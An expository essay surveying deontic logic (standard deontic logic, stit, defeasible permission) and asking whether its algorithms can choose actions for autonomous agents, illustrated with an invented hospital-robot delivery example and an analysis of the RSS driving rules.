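# Whether deontic logic can guide the decisions of autonomous agents

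## Deontic logic and the decisions of an autonomous agent

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies what follows from statements of obligation, permission and prohibition. Islamic thinkers, as early as the tenth century, and medieval European philosophers noticed that these notions behave rather like necessity and possibility. The modern, symbolic discipline dates from 1951, when the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published the paper *Deontic Logic*.

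Computer scientists later took an interest in deontic logic because they were building systems that act by themselves under rules, such as delivery robots, cars, and trading software. These systems have to do something at every moment, and the people around them want their actions to respect the rules. A logic that can state the rules correctly may still not help a system choose an action.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

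The basic vocabulary has three operators. For any statement p, such as "the car stops at the sign", Op means that p is obligatory, Pp that p is permitted and Fp that p is forbidden. One of them is enough, since it defines the other two. Starting from O, and writing ¬ for "not":

- Pp = ¬O¬p (p is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory)
- Fp = O¬p (p is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory)

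Von Wright started from permission instead. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if leaving it undone is forbidden. The two approaches are equivalent. Von Wright called acts that are neither obligatory nor forbidden "indifferent", and gave the example of smoking in a smoking compartment. The word was a poor choice because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) points out, attending a meeting may be optional without being a matter of indifference. Optional acts are the awkward ones for an agent that has to choose, because the norms don't determine whether it should do them.

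The definitions in deontic logic follow the pattern of those in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, where "possible" means "not necessary that not". The two logics differ in that whatever is necessary is true, whereas people often don't do what is obligatory. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, illustrates this with a self-driving car. Suppose a programmer writes the norm "the car should stop at the stop sign" as a necessity. Then the car stops in every possible world, which makes the norm impossible to break, even though a car with failed brakes does break it.

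*Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken's survey of the field and its uses, mentions a library database with the rule that borrowers ought to return books within three weeks. If the database treated this rule as a hard constraint, it could not record that a book was late, which the librarian needs to know. Similarly, a hospital that wants to keep a robot out of a room can fit a lock that the robot cannot open, in which case entering is not among the robot's options and no norm is necessary. Or it can instruct the robot to stay out, which leaves the robot able to enter in an emergency, but also able to disobey.

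Alan Anderson and Stig Kanger independently defined obligation in a way that allows for violation. In Anderson's version, a constant v stands for "someone has violated a norm", and Op means that, necessarily, if p is false then v is true. The definition still uses necessity, but to connect the failure of p to a violation, so it no longer rules that failure out.

### Standard deontic logic

Most later work starts from, or reacts against, standard deontic logic (SDL). Its semantics uses possible worlds, which are ways things might be. Some of these worlds are ideal by the norms in force, meaning that everything obligatory holds in them. Op is true if p holds in all the ideal worlds, Pp if p holds in at least one, and Fp if p holds in none. The only further condition is that at least one ideal world must exist.

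On top of ordinary propositional logic, SDL has two axioms and a rule (the arrow stands for "if ... then"):

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p implies q, and p ought to be so, then q ought to be so.
- D: Op → Pp. Whatever is obligatory is permitted.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem of the logic, so is Op.

Few logicians would defend the necessitation rule on its merits. It makes every tautology obligatory, and they keep it mostly because it places SDL among the well-studied "normal" modal logics. D, the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted, is more substantive. If p is obligatory, it holds in every ideal world. Since there is at least one such world, p holds in at least one, which is what "permitted" means. If there were no ideal worlds, D would fail, because everything would be trivially obligatory and nothing would be permitted. D is also equivalent to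 the claim that obligations never conflict, ¬(Op ∧ O¬p), where ∧ is "and".

Logicians call this system KD, after its two axioms. McNamara and Prakken describe it as the modal logic T with "whatever is necessary is true" replaced by "whatever is obligatory is permitted". Shea-Blymyer mistakenly classes SDL as an S5 logic. S5 is much stronger and includes the axiom that whatever is necessary is true, so under S5 every obligation would be fulfilled and it would again be impossible to run the stop sign. Even KD45, which adds two other S5 principles to KD but omits that axiom, is doubtful. A textbook chapter, also titled *Deontic Logic*, observes that those two principles together require the system of norms to stay the same from world to world, which is implausible for most familiar obligations.

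Von Wright's 1951 system differed slightly from SDL. He rejected necessitation, and he applied his operators to kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, whereas SDL applies them to statements. One odd consequence, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic*, is that his system could not express that an agent has violated an obligation. The formula for that is Op ∧ ¬p, which requires p to be a statement that can be false. Logicians soon switched to statements, and von Wright followed them.

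*Deontic Logic* (Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, 2013) calls the "standard" in "standard deontic logic" a misnomer, because the field no longer regards the system as a standard. Critics had faulted it for failing to handle the duties that arise when an agent has violated another duty. It is still the reference point, partly because it is simple enough to show precisely where problems arise.

### From ideal worlds to actions

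An agent chooses an action rather than a world, and the world that results also depends on other agents and on luck. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) points out that even all the agents acting together may be unable to bring about an ideal state of affairs.

The philosopher John Horty illustrates the problem with a gambling example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Someone with $5 can gamble it or keep it. If he gambles, he may win another $5 or lose the $5 he has. Suppose that worlds with more money in them are better. The best worlds are then the ones in which he wins, and he gambles in all of them, so on the ideal-worlds semantics it ought to be that he gambles. But no sensible adviser would tell him to gamble without knowing the odds. Critics reply that similar puzzles arise where no agent is involved, or that a different semantics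 for O avoids this one. Either way, a designer cannot derive "it ought to be that the robot does x" from the ideal worlds and give it to the robot as an instruction.

Von Wright had hinted at a remedy in a later paper, *Deontic Logics*, which suggested reading the operators as "it is permitted to see to it that" and "it is obligatory to see to it that". Logicians turned "sees to it that" into a separate operator, stit, and so added actions to the semantics.

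Many complete courses of events, called histories, pass through the moment at which an agent must act and diverge afterwards. The agent's options divide these histories into non-overlapping groups, one per action. By acting, the agent rules out every history outside the chosen group. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), where the agents may be cars in traffic, therefore identifies an action with the set of histories that can still come about after the agent has taken it.

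*Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) sets out the logician Brian Chellas's definition of guaranteeing a result. An agent sees to it that p if p holds on every history consistent with its current choice. A braking car sees to it that it stops before the line only if it does so in every future that braking leaves open, on ice as well as on dry road. Stit theories also assume that agents choose independently, so no agent's choice can remove an option that another agent has at the same moment.

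With such an operator, one can distinguish norms that ordinary English conflates. "Jane ought not to light the candle" requires only that Jane refrain. "Jane ought to see to it that the candle stays unlit" also requires, on most accounts of agency, that she keep everybody else from lighting it, say by locking it in a box. Whoever writes "no contamination in the corridor" into a robot's norms needs to specify whether the robot must only avoid contaminating the corridor or must also prevent others from doing so.

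### A robot in a hospital corridor

The following example is invented. A robot carries medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward, and a patient is standing in the direct passage. The robot can wait for the patient to move on (W), which gets the parcel to the ward in 10 minutes. It can go round by the lobby (L), in 6 minutes, or cut through a sterile corridor (S), in 2. Or it can squeeze past the patient (Q), in 1. It must take exactly one of these options, the times are certain, and only Q brings it within a metre of anybody. Four norms apply:

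- n1 forbids the sterile corridor.
- n2 forbids passing within a metre of a person.
- n3 requires delivery within 5 minutes if the parcel is urgent.
- n4 permits the sterile corridor for an urgent parcel if a nurse has authorised it.

Two facts decide which norms bite: whether the parcel is urgent, and whether a nurse has given the authorisation. They produce three cases.

| Option | Minutes | Case A: routine parcel | Case B: urgent, authorised | Case C: urgent, not authorised |
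|---|---|---|---|---|
| W (wait) | 10 | permitted | violates n3 | violates n3 |
| L (lobby) | 6 | permitted | violates n3 | violates n3 |
| S (sterile corridor) | 2 | violates n1 | permitted | violates n1 |
| Q (squeeze past) | 1 | violates n2 | violates n2 | violates n2 |

In Case A the ideal worlds contain neither S nor Q, so in each of them the robot waits (W) or goes by the lobby (L). The robot therefore ought to do W or L, but it does not follow that it ought to do W, or that it ought to do L.

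Case B is the comfortable one. Only S survives, and since the robot must do one of the four things, S is obligatory. Even here there is a wrinkle, because in SDL "S is forbidden" means "S is not permitted", and a designer who simply entered n1 and n4 side by side would have entered a contradiction. The example therefore treats n4 as an exception that suspends n1. (W and L in Case A have only weak permission, in that no norm forbids them, while n4 gives S a strong permission by naming it.)

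In Case C every option violates a norm. The conflict arises because the hospital did not foresee an urgent parcel, a blocked passage and an absent nurse on the same afternoon. Each norm is reasonable, and the hospital may have made no mistake in writing them.

### What a decision algorithm has to do

A decision algorithm for a robot like this one takes the situation, the available actions and the norms, and returns one of those actions for the robot to perform. Von Wright's paper also sets out a "decision problem", but it concerns whether a formula is a logical truth, and solving it perfectly would not by itself select an action for the robot to take with the patient. The preprint *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes the output of deontic frameworks as decisions of the form "permitted/forbidden/obligatory". To turn these verdicts on actions into a choice, the algorithm must meet four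 requirements.

An autonomous agent's decision procedure must return exactly one action. In Case A, a flawless account of the norms leaves two routes open to the robot. A coin toss would settle the choice. Most people would probably prefer the lobby, which is four minutes quicker, but none of the four norms favours early delivery of a routine parcel, so this preference must come from something other than the norms.

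The robot must also decide in time. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* (Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling, 2003) quotes a classical definition that requires an intelligent agent to "respond in a timely fashion" to changes in its environment. The same survey found that most executable logic-based languages of the time were too inefficient for anything beyond simple prototypes. While the hospital robot is computing, it is in effect waiting. Suppose in Case B that the five minutes run from the moment it receives the parcel. The sterile corridor takes two minutes, so the robot has three minutes to decide. If it takes longer, S violates n3 as well, and the robot loses its only compliant option.

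Norms can also conflict. Von Wright considered the possibility that an act and its negation are both forbidden, which would leave the agent no permitted way to act, and asked whether such a prohibition is illogical. He decided that it is, because ordinary speakers refuse to call the same act both obligatory and forbidden, and he adopted a Principle of Permission, under which either an act or its negation must be permitted. Case C breaks this principle because waiting and not waiting are both forbidden. Not waiting means doing L, S or Q, all of which are forbidden, and on von Wright's own rules a choice among forbidden acts is itself forbidden. In SDL the norms of Case C contradict axiom D, and since anything follows from a contradiction, all four options come out as both obligatory and forbidden. Broersen and colleagues conclude that the early systems, which excluded conflicts, are unsuitable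 for analysing normative reasoning. A logician can reject the norms of Case C as inconsistent and ask for better ones, but the robot must still decide what to do with the parcel, so it needs some way to resolve the conflict.

Finally, the algorithm must cope with uncertainty. The three cases differ in two facts, and the robot may be wrong about either. If it misreads an urgent label as routine, it waits and unknowingly violates n3. If it mistakes a garbled message for a nurse's authorisation, it drives into the sterile corridor and violates n1. If a genuine authorisation fails to reach it, it wrongly concludes that its norms conflict. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, call deciding under both conflict and uncertainty a fundamental challenge for autonomous systems. *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) includes uncertainty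 in the definition of obligation, so that what an agent ought to do depends on which action leads to the outcome with the highest expected deontic value. A robot that used this definition would need to know how likely it is that the nurse gave authorisation and how bad it would be to be wrong, but n1 to n4 don't include either value.

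## What logical algorithms compute, and why it is not yet a choice

Computers can usefully apply deontic logic through proof search and model checking. Proof search works out what follows from a set of norms and facts. Model checking examines a model of a machine, such as a car's controller, to find out which obligations the machine has. Both give correct answers about actions, but a robot that had all of these answers might still not have chosen what to do for the patient, because the answers may not single out one action.

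### Searching for a proof

An obligation follows from some norms and facts if the formula "if these norms and facts hold, then so does this obligation" is valid, meaning that it is true in every model the logic allows. In *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, Lyon and van Berkel (2024) give an algorithm that checks whether a formula is valid in a logic of obligation built on stit.

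Their models describe a single moment of choice, and an option is a set of worlds rather than histories. At least one of an agent's options is optimal, and every world in an optimal option is also optimal. An agent ought to see to it that p if p holds in all of the agent's optimal worlds.

The algorithm applies the rules of the logic in reverse. In effect, it assumes that the formula is false somewhere and tries to build a model in which this is so. Take the principle that ought implies can: if an agent ought to see to it that p, then one of its options guarantees p. The search goes roughly like this:

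1. Suppose the principle fails. Then the agent ought to see to it that p, but none of its options guarantees p.
2. At least one world is optimal for the agent. Call it z.
3. The option containing z does not guarantee p, so it also contains a world u in which p is false.
4. Since z is optimal, its whole option is optimal, and so u is optimal too.
5. The agent ought to see to it that p, so p holds in every optimal world, including u. But p is false in u.

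The attempt to build a model ended in a contradiction, so the principle is valid, and reversing the steps gives a proof of it. If there had been no contradiction and no rule could add anything more, the model built so far would have been a counter-model, a concrete situation in which the principle is false. The algorithm therefore always returns a reason along with its answer. Lyon and van Berkel value these reasons as explanations, although they expect them to serve experts rather than laypeople.

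A naive version of this search can run forever. Lyon and van Berkel give the example of a formula stating that agent 1 can guarantee p or agent 2 can guarantee q, where each agent has at most two options. To refute it, the algorithm has to show that no option of agent 1 guarantees p and no option of agent 2 guarantees q. Every world it adds requires further worlds in which p or q fails, and those worlds require more in turn. Lyon and van Berkel prevent this with loop checking. The algorithm records which world each new world was added from, and when a new world has the same formulas as one of its ancestors, it stops extending that branch and uses the ancestor instead. Only finitely many formulas can appear in a search, so every branch eventually repeats itself and the search ends. A 2020 procedure by Negri and Pavlović, for stit without obligations, lacks loop checking and can fail to stop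 on the same formula.

Logicians already knew that some procedure must exist, because Murakami had shown in 2004 that the logic is decidable, by proving that any formula with a model has a finite one. Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello took a first practical step in 2005, when they encoded a proof system for deontic stit in Athena, a program that verifies proofs. Athena could confirm that a proof was correct, but the researchers did not specify a search that was sure to terminate, and a failed search did not show why it had failed.

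In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) could name only a handful of implemented tools, among them a theorem prover for standard deontic logic and an implementation of a logic of conditional obligation in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent produced the Isabelle/HOL implementation in 2018, translating the deontic logic into higher-order logic so that general-purpose provers could handle it. The LogiKEy framework extends this approach to other normative theories. The approach lets a designer switch deontic logics without writing a new prover, but higher-order logic is undecidable, so a general prover may never return an answer.

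### Duties, compliance and joint fulfilment

Lyon and van Berkel illustrate three uses of their algorithm with the example of Yara, who has promised to return a hammer to her friend Kai before noon.

*Duty checking* determines whether an agent has a particular obligation. Suppose Yara ought to be at Kai's by noon, and walking would get her there in time. Asked whether she ought to walk, the algorithm returns a counter-model containing an optimal world in which she arrives on time another way, perhaps by bus. If walking is the only way to get there by noon, it returns a proof that she ought to walk.

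*Compliance checking* determines whether an action that the agent is considering would violate a norm. The algorithm tries to derive an obligation not to perform the action. If it cannot derive that Yara ought not to take the car, then taking the car complies. Testing whether the action is consistent with the norms would not work, because an action can violate a norm and still be logically consistent with it. A cyclist who ought to keep left can cycle on the right without any inconsistency, since otherwise she could not violate the norm at all.

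*Joint fulfilment checking* determines whether the agent can satisfy all its obligations together. Suppose Yara has also promised to collect a package from a post office that closes at noon, and she cannot keep both promises. The algorithm derives a contradiction from the two promises and this fact.

For Case A of the hospital example, the routine parcel, the algorithm would return the following:

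| Question | Answer | Reason returned |
|---|---|---|
| Ought the robot to do W or L? | yes | a proof: n1 excludes S, n2 excludes Q, and only W and L remain |
| Ought it to wait (W)? | no | a model in which it complies by going round by the lobby |
| Ought it to go by the lobby (L)? | no | a model in which it complies by waiting |
| Does W comply? | yes | a model in which waiting violates nothing |
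| Does L comply? | yes | a model in which the lobby violates nothing |
| Does S comply? | no | a proof from n1 |
| Does Q comply? | no | a proof from n2 |

So "W or L" is obligatory, and each of the two is permitted. The algorithm's answers are all correct, but they don't determine which way the robot should go.

"Permitted" here means only that the algorithm has failed to prove that waiting is forbidden. There are models in which n1 and n2 hold and waiting is forbidden for some other reason. Concluding that waiting is permitted therefore assumes that the hospital's list of norms is complete. Even then, as Lyon and van Berkel acknowledge, we can't infer the action's deontic value from a positive result. The action may be merely compatible with what the agent ought to do.

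Duty checking does resolve Case B once the designer has written n4 into n1 as an exception, because the algorithm then proves that the robot ought to do S. In Case C, an algorithm would prove that the robot cannot satisfy all its norms, because n3 requires S or Q, n1 excludes S, and n2 excludes Q. A hospital manager could use this proof to get the norms amended, but it is of little help to the robot. Duty checking is of little help either, since everything follows from a contradiction. This is why Lyon and van Berkel assume consistent norms and facts for duty checking and compliance checking.

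These checks are better suited to judging an action than to choosing one. An auditor who reads in the robot's log that it went through the sterile corridor on Tuesday has one action to assess and needs only a compliance check. The robot had four candidate actions to choose from. It could have checked each of them, but two would have passed in Case A and none in Case C.

### How long an answer takes

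The robot's problem is tiny, but the computation these checks require can grow very quickly with the length of the formula. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* establishes how quickly for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a given stit formula is true in some model. A formula is valid exactly when its negation has no model, so a test for satisfiability can also be used to test validity.

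For a single agent, the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, as it can check a completed timetable. It is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a method that is fast on all instances of such a problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Still, programs often solve large instances in practice.

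For several agents, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. The certificate may now be exponentially longer than the formula, and the time needed to verify it grows accordingly. It has been proved, not just conjectured, that no algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the length of the formula. At a billion steps a second, 2^50 steps take 13 days, and the robot in Case B had three minutes. These are worst cases, and many formulas that a designer would write are far easier.

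The formulas also contain no obligations or temporal operators, so they cannot express "within 5 minutes" directly. According to Lyon and van Berkel, it is an open question whether any algorithm can decide several of the logics that add time to deontic stit. The results also concern only individual agents. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) describes group stit, whose operator means that a group sees to it that something is true regardless of what everybody else chooses. A designer who wants to state what two robots can guarantee together needs such an operator, and cannot assume that the same bounds apply.

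Lyon and van Berkel concede that logical methods may not be the best choice when an agent must decide quickly, but recommend them because their reasoning is transparent. Their algorithm is guaranteed to stop, but not necessarily before a deadline. In 2024, they listed writing and evaluating a theorem prover based on the algorithm as future work.

A designer could avoid some of the delay by running the checks in advance and storing the answers. This would work well for the hospital robot, whose norms depend on two yes-or-no facts and so require only four combinations, but twenty such facts would produce over a million. Faster answers would also leave the problem of selection unsolved, because the algorithm would still return the same table for Case A.

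### Checking the obligations of a controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas start from a controller rather than a list of norms. They want to know which obligations the controller has, so that an engineer can compare them with the obligations it was supposed to have. They stress that having an obligation is different from meeting it.

The controller is an automaton consisting of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the transitions to which each action may lead. One action can lead to several states because the result also depends on the environment. Each transition has a numerical weight, and a rule combines the weights along an infinite run into a value for the run. If the weights are times to collision, for example, the value of a run might be its smallest weight. The obligations are derived from these values using the philosopher John Horty's dominance act utilitarianism.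 Roughly, an action is optimal unless another action is better whatever the other agents do, and an agent ought to ensure whatever every one of its optimal actions guarantees.

To check whether an agent ought to see to it that A, the algorithm computes the best and worst values that can result from each action available in the current state. It discards any action whose best value is lower than the worst value of some other action. Suppose one action can yield values from 5 to 9, another from 3 to 8, and a third from 0 to 2. The algorithm discards the third because its best value is lower than the worst value of either of the others. The ranges of the first two overlap, so both actions are optimal. The algorithm then uses an ordinary model checker to test whether A holds on every run that begins with an optimal action. If A fails on any of these runs, the agent does not have the obligation.

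The running time is at most of the order of 2σ(|T| + c + |T|·2^n), where |T| is the number of states and transitions, σ is the largest number of transitions out of any one state, c is the time needed to find the best and worst values, and n is the length of the formula. Leaving c aside, doubling the size of the controller about doubles the running time, but adding just one symbol to the formula can also double it. This is acceptable because controllers are large and obligations are usually short. Conditional obligations take longer, by a factor that includes σ^τ, where τ is the number of steps it takes to establish whether the condition holds. With three transitions per state and ten steps, σ^τ is 59,049.

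Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried the method on a published controller that merges a car onto a motorway and takes it off again. They first confirmed that the car could get onto the motorway, that it could reach the exit within four steps, and that at least one of its futures contained no collision. Then they checked whether the car had an obligation to ensure that it never collides. It had none, except in the state where it has aborted its entry to the motorway. It was not even obliged to avoid a collision at the next step. In this logic, an agent is obliged to bring about a result only if it can guarantee that result, and the car cannot guarantee that there will be no collision because another car may drive recklessly. Adding the condition that no collision ever happens made no difference.

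This seems right about guarantees but rather odd for cars, since most people would want a car to have some obligation regarding collisions even though other drivers exist. To obtain such an obligation, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas gave the car a choice between yielding and not yielding, and added a second car that avoids collisions unless it turns aggressive just as the first refuses to yield. With a heavy weight on yielding, the first car has an obligation not to collide at the next step. With other weights, under which not yielding is also optimal, the first car loses that obligation and is permitted to drive aggressively.

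The weights had a similar effect on another permission. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas supposed that the car was an ambulance, which sometimes needs to leave the motorway early. The original controller permits this, but the modified one does not when its weights make courteous cruising optimal.

So the checker shows which obligations follow from the designer's numbers. This is useful because engineers who adjust weights seldom know which obligations they are giving the machine. The checker does not show that the numbers or the obligations are right.

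An agent's obligations can also change as it acts. An agent that ought now to ensure that p holds at the next moment may, at that moment, no longer be obliged to ensure p. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give an example in which the agent takes a suboptimal action and reaches a state where the best thing to do no longer includes p. The obligation does carry over if the agent acts optimally. To work out its obligations throughout a journey, an agent must therefore take into account its own choices, which the obligations were supposed to guide.

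### An industry standard under examination

The same study also tries to express Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in deontic logic. RSS is a set of rules for self-driving cars proposed by Intel's Mobileye division. Its proponents argue that there would be no accidents if every car followed it. Mobileye expressed the rules with equations of motion, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wanted to know what they imply as norms.

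They considered two of the six rules too vague to formalise. One tells cars to be careful where visibility is limited, and the other tells them to avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another. A third rule, "Do not hit someone from behind", has two plausible readings. It may require the car to see to it that there is no rear-end collision, or only to refrain from deliberately causing one. Once a collision is inevitable, the first obligation lapses, while the second stays in force and the car trivially satisfies it.

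The rule that drivers give the right of way and do not take it was harder to formalize. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first rendered it as an obligation on each car to see to it that either it does not proceed or all the others have given way to it. But a car sliding on a wet road cannot help proceeding, so the logic implies that it ought to see to it that all the others give way, which it cannot control. They rejected this as unreasonable and instead wrote that the car ought to see to it that, at all times, if it does not have the right of way, it does not proceed.

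The replacement does not appear to solve the problem. "If it does not have the right of way, it does not proceed" is logically equivalent to "it has the right of way or it does not proceed", so the same proof applies, and the sliding car's obligation again reduces to having the right of way. Two specialists apparently missed this, which is a fairly good reason to have a machine do the checking.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main criticism is that RSS would allow a car to facilitate accidents between other cars. RSS makes a car responsible only for collisions it is involved in. But a driver who brakes repeatedly may cause the car behind to do the same, and a third car may then run into that one. They interpret RSS as allowing a car to refrain from refraining from facilitating such a collision. In the stit logic they use, refraining from refraining from an action is equivalent to doing it.

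They derive this from a known equivalence in the logic, not from a run of the model checker, and its force depends on how RSS is translated into the logic. In the stit sense, seeing to it that an accident happens means guaranteeing it, and a driver who brakes repeatedly makes an accident more likely but hardly guarantees one. RSS also contains no statement that a car may refrain from refraining, and whether that omission amounts to a permission depends on what one means by permission. Lyon and van Berkel mention in a footnote that the equivalence fails in some stit logics, where agents may make infinitely many choices in a finite time. The complaint that RSS ignores chain reactions is reasonable, but everyday experience of driving had already suggested it to Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, and the logic made it precise.

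### Why the answers leave the choice open

Suppose that all of these tools worked perfectly and instantly. There would still be an argument that a set of norms does not tell an agent what to do:

1. A normative specification, together with the facts, sorts the available actions into forbidden, permitted and obligatory.
2. The agent must perform exactly one action.
3. Often several actions are permitted, or none.
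4. Logical consequence adds no order among the permitted actions.

The specification therefore does not always determine the action, although it does in Case B.

Premise 2 still holds when an agent does nothing or asks for help, because these are also things the agent does. Waiting for the patient to move is one of the robot's four options, and calling a nurse would be a fifth if the robot could do it. The premise also holds if the robot tosses a coin, because after the toss it goes one way or the other. In stit models the premise holds by construction, because options never overlap.

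Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and a critic could respond that the hospital has written too few norms. If it added "take the fastest route that complies with the other norms", only the lobby would remain in Case A. That is true, and the designer should probably write such a norm where one is available. But the norms would have to settle every situation the robot might meet, and this one would not decide between two equally fast routes. Several options would also remain if the actions were described in more detail, since the robot can cross the lobby at different speeds and along different paths past the furniture, and no hospital will write norms for all of this.

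Adding more norms may also be a mistake, because some permissions exist so that the agent can decide. Under one of the RSS rules, a car need not wait for a perfect gap before changing lanes. The rule is meant to let cars drive assertively without requiring them to, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalise it as a permission. Replacing the permission with an obligation would close the gap in the specification but defeat the rule's purpose. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas remark that a car might still drive conservatively, depending on its rewards, which shows that they expect the decision to come from the rewards.

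Premise 4 can be proved for cases like Case A. Logical consequence does not depend on names, so if a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when two names are swapped throughout. The norms of Case A mention S and Q but neither W nor L, and none of them uses the journey times. Without those times, swapping W and L leaves the premises unchanged. So if "W is preferable to L" followed from them, "L is preferable to W" would follow as well, and the robot would still have no basis for choosing between them. Adding the times lets the robot infer that the lobby is quicker, but not that it ought to take speed into account.

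The best objection to premises 1 and 4 together is that a specification can contain more than three labels. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, criticise standard deontic logic because it sorts worlds only into ideal and non-ideal, whereas many situations call for a trade-off between violations. They explain that since the late 1960s logicians have borrowed from the theory of rational choice and ordered worlds from better to worse. Dominance act utilitarianism also starts with values. With such a logic, an algorithm may well derive that one compliant action is better than another.

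It can do so only because somebody supplied the ordering. Logical consequence still adds no order, but the objection shows that a specification may already contain one, in which case the designer has done part of the choosing in advance. How much of the choosing is done depends on the ordering. Shea-Blymyer describes a moment at which an agent has three actions, two of them optimal, and no obligation to choose one of those two over the other. If the hospital gave W and L the same value, its robot would be in that position and would still need a tie-breaking rule.

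## What it means for an action to be permitted

In Case A of the hospital example, the robot may wait because no norm forbids waiting. In Case B, it may use the sterile corridor because a nurse has authorised it under n4. English uses "may" for both permissions, but they differ. The permission to wait would end if the hospital added a norm against waiting, whereas the permission to use the corridor is itself a norm and prevails over another norm.

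### Missing prohibitions and explicit permissions

Standard deontic logic defines permission as the dual of obligation, ¬O¬p. For an agent, this means that some way of doing p violates no obligation. Broersen and colleagues write that logicians long "naively assumed" that permission was no more than this.

When an agent uses a program to derive obligations from a list of norms, an action is weakly permitted if the program does not derive an obligation not to do it. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) observes that weak permission coincides with the dual of obligation, at least when the obligations are unconditional. Weak permission lets the agent act without violating any obligation it has derived, but does not protect against a prohibition that somebody adds later.

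An action is strongly permitted if a norm explicitly permits it. Von Wright defines such an act as "not forbidden but subject to norm" (quoted in Hansen and van der Torre, *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms*, 2008). An act the hospital never considered can therefore be weakly but not strongly permitted. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) gives this as the reason strong permission needs its own operator.

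The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin argued that "permission" has only one prescriptive sense, and that "weak" and "strong" merely describe how a permission arises within a system of norms. But how it arises matters to an agent, because an explicit permission can have effects that the absence of a prohibition can't.

An explicit permission can create an exception, as n4 does to n1. It can also limit what anyone may forbid later, which Broersen and colleagues call dynamic permission and compare to a constitutional right. If the hospital has explicitly permitted authorised robots to use the corridor, it cannot consistently forbid them to open the corridor's only door. Opening the door is then dynamically permitted, although no norm mentions it. Input/output logic, which treats norms as rules that turn facts into obligations and permissions, defines these notions exactly.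 *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2023) extends input/output logic's account of weak and strong permission to the whole family of such logics.

### Rules that other rules can defeat

Defeasible logic is a practical way to compute permissions. A defeasible rule supports its conclusion unless something defeats it. The version in Governatori and colleagues has three types of rule:

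- An obligation rule, such as Order ⇒O Pay. A customer who places an order ought to pay.
- A permission rule, such as Order, Creditor ⇒P ¬Pay. A customer to whom the seller already owes the same amount may refrain from paying.
- A defeater, such as SpecialOrder, PremiumCustomer ⇝ ¬PayBy7Days. It blocks the obligation to pay within seven days, but on its own it supports no conclusion.

A superiority relation ranks some of the rules above others. To derive an obligation to do q, the program goes through these steps:

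1. It finds an obligation rule for q whose conditions all hold.
2. It collects all the rules for the opposite of q whose conditions hold, including permission rules and defeaters.
3. It checks that each of them ranks below some applicable rule for q. Any type of rule can beat an obligation rule in this way, but only an obligation rule can beat a permission rule or a defeater.

If the check for an obligation to do q fails, the program records that q is not obligatory, and the opposite of q is then weakly permitted. To derive a strong permission to do q, the program needs a permission rule for q, and each applicable obligation rule against q must rank below some applicable rule for q. The program can ignore permission rules against q, because permission to enter a room doesn't conflict with permission to stay out. The running time grows linearly with the size of the rule set, far more slowly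 than in the worst cases for stit logics.

Suppose a city bans private cars at weekends when air pollution is high, and permits them in emergencies:

- r1: Weekend, AirPollution ⇒O ¬UseCar
- r2: Emergency ⇒P UseCar

In an emergency, r2 blocks the ban. A defeater would block it too, and Governatori and colleagues regard either as a reasonable way to write an explicit permission. An obligation rule would be unsuitable because it would require the action. If a designer represented a "U-turn permitted" sign by an obligation rule that outranks the general ban on U-turns, every driver who reached the sign would have to make a U-turn.

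Their park example has two obligation rules and no ranking between them:

- r1: Park, Vehicle ⇒O ¬Enter
- r2: Park, Emergency ⇒O Enter

An ambulance on an emergency call arrives at the gate, so both rules apply. The program can't derive an obligation to stay out, because r1 supports that obligation but doesn't rank above r2, which opposes it. It can't derive an obligation to enter either, because r2 doesn't rank above r1. Since neither entering nor staying out is obligatory, neither is forbidden, and both are weakly permitted.

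"Weakly permitted" covers both gaps in the norms and conflicts between them. The robot in Case A may wait because no norm forbids waiting, while the ambulance may enter because a norm against entering and a norm requiring it cancel out. An agent that stores only the label cannot distinguish the two cases.

Some logicians would not accept the result. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2019) defends a sceptical policy, under which we don't know which of two conflicting norms' conclusions holds until we know which norm is stronger. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) prefers a credulous policy, under which the agent accepts a conclusion if it belongs to at least one maximal consistent set of conclusions. Piazza and Sabatini object that scepticism discards viable obligations too early. On a credulous policy,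 the ambulance would have one set of conclusions in which it must enter and another in which it must stay out, and it would still have to choose between them.

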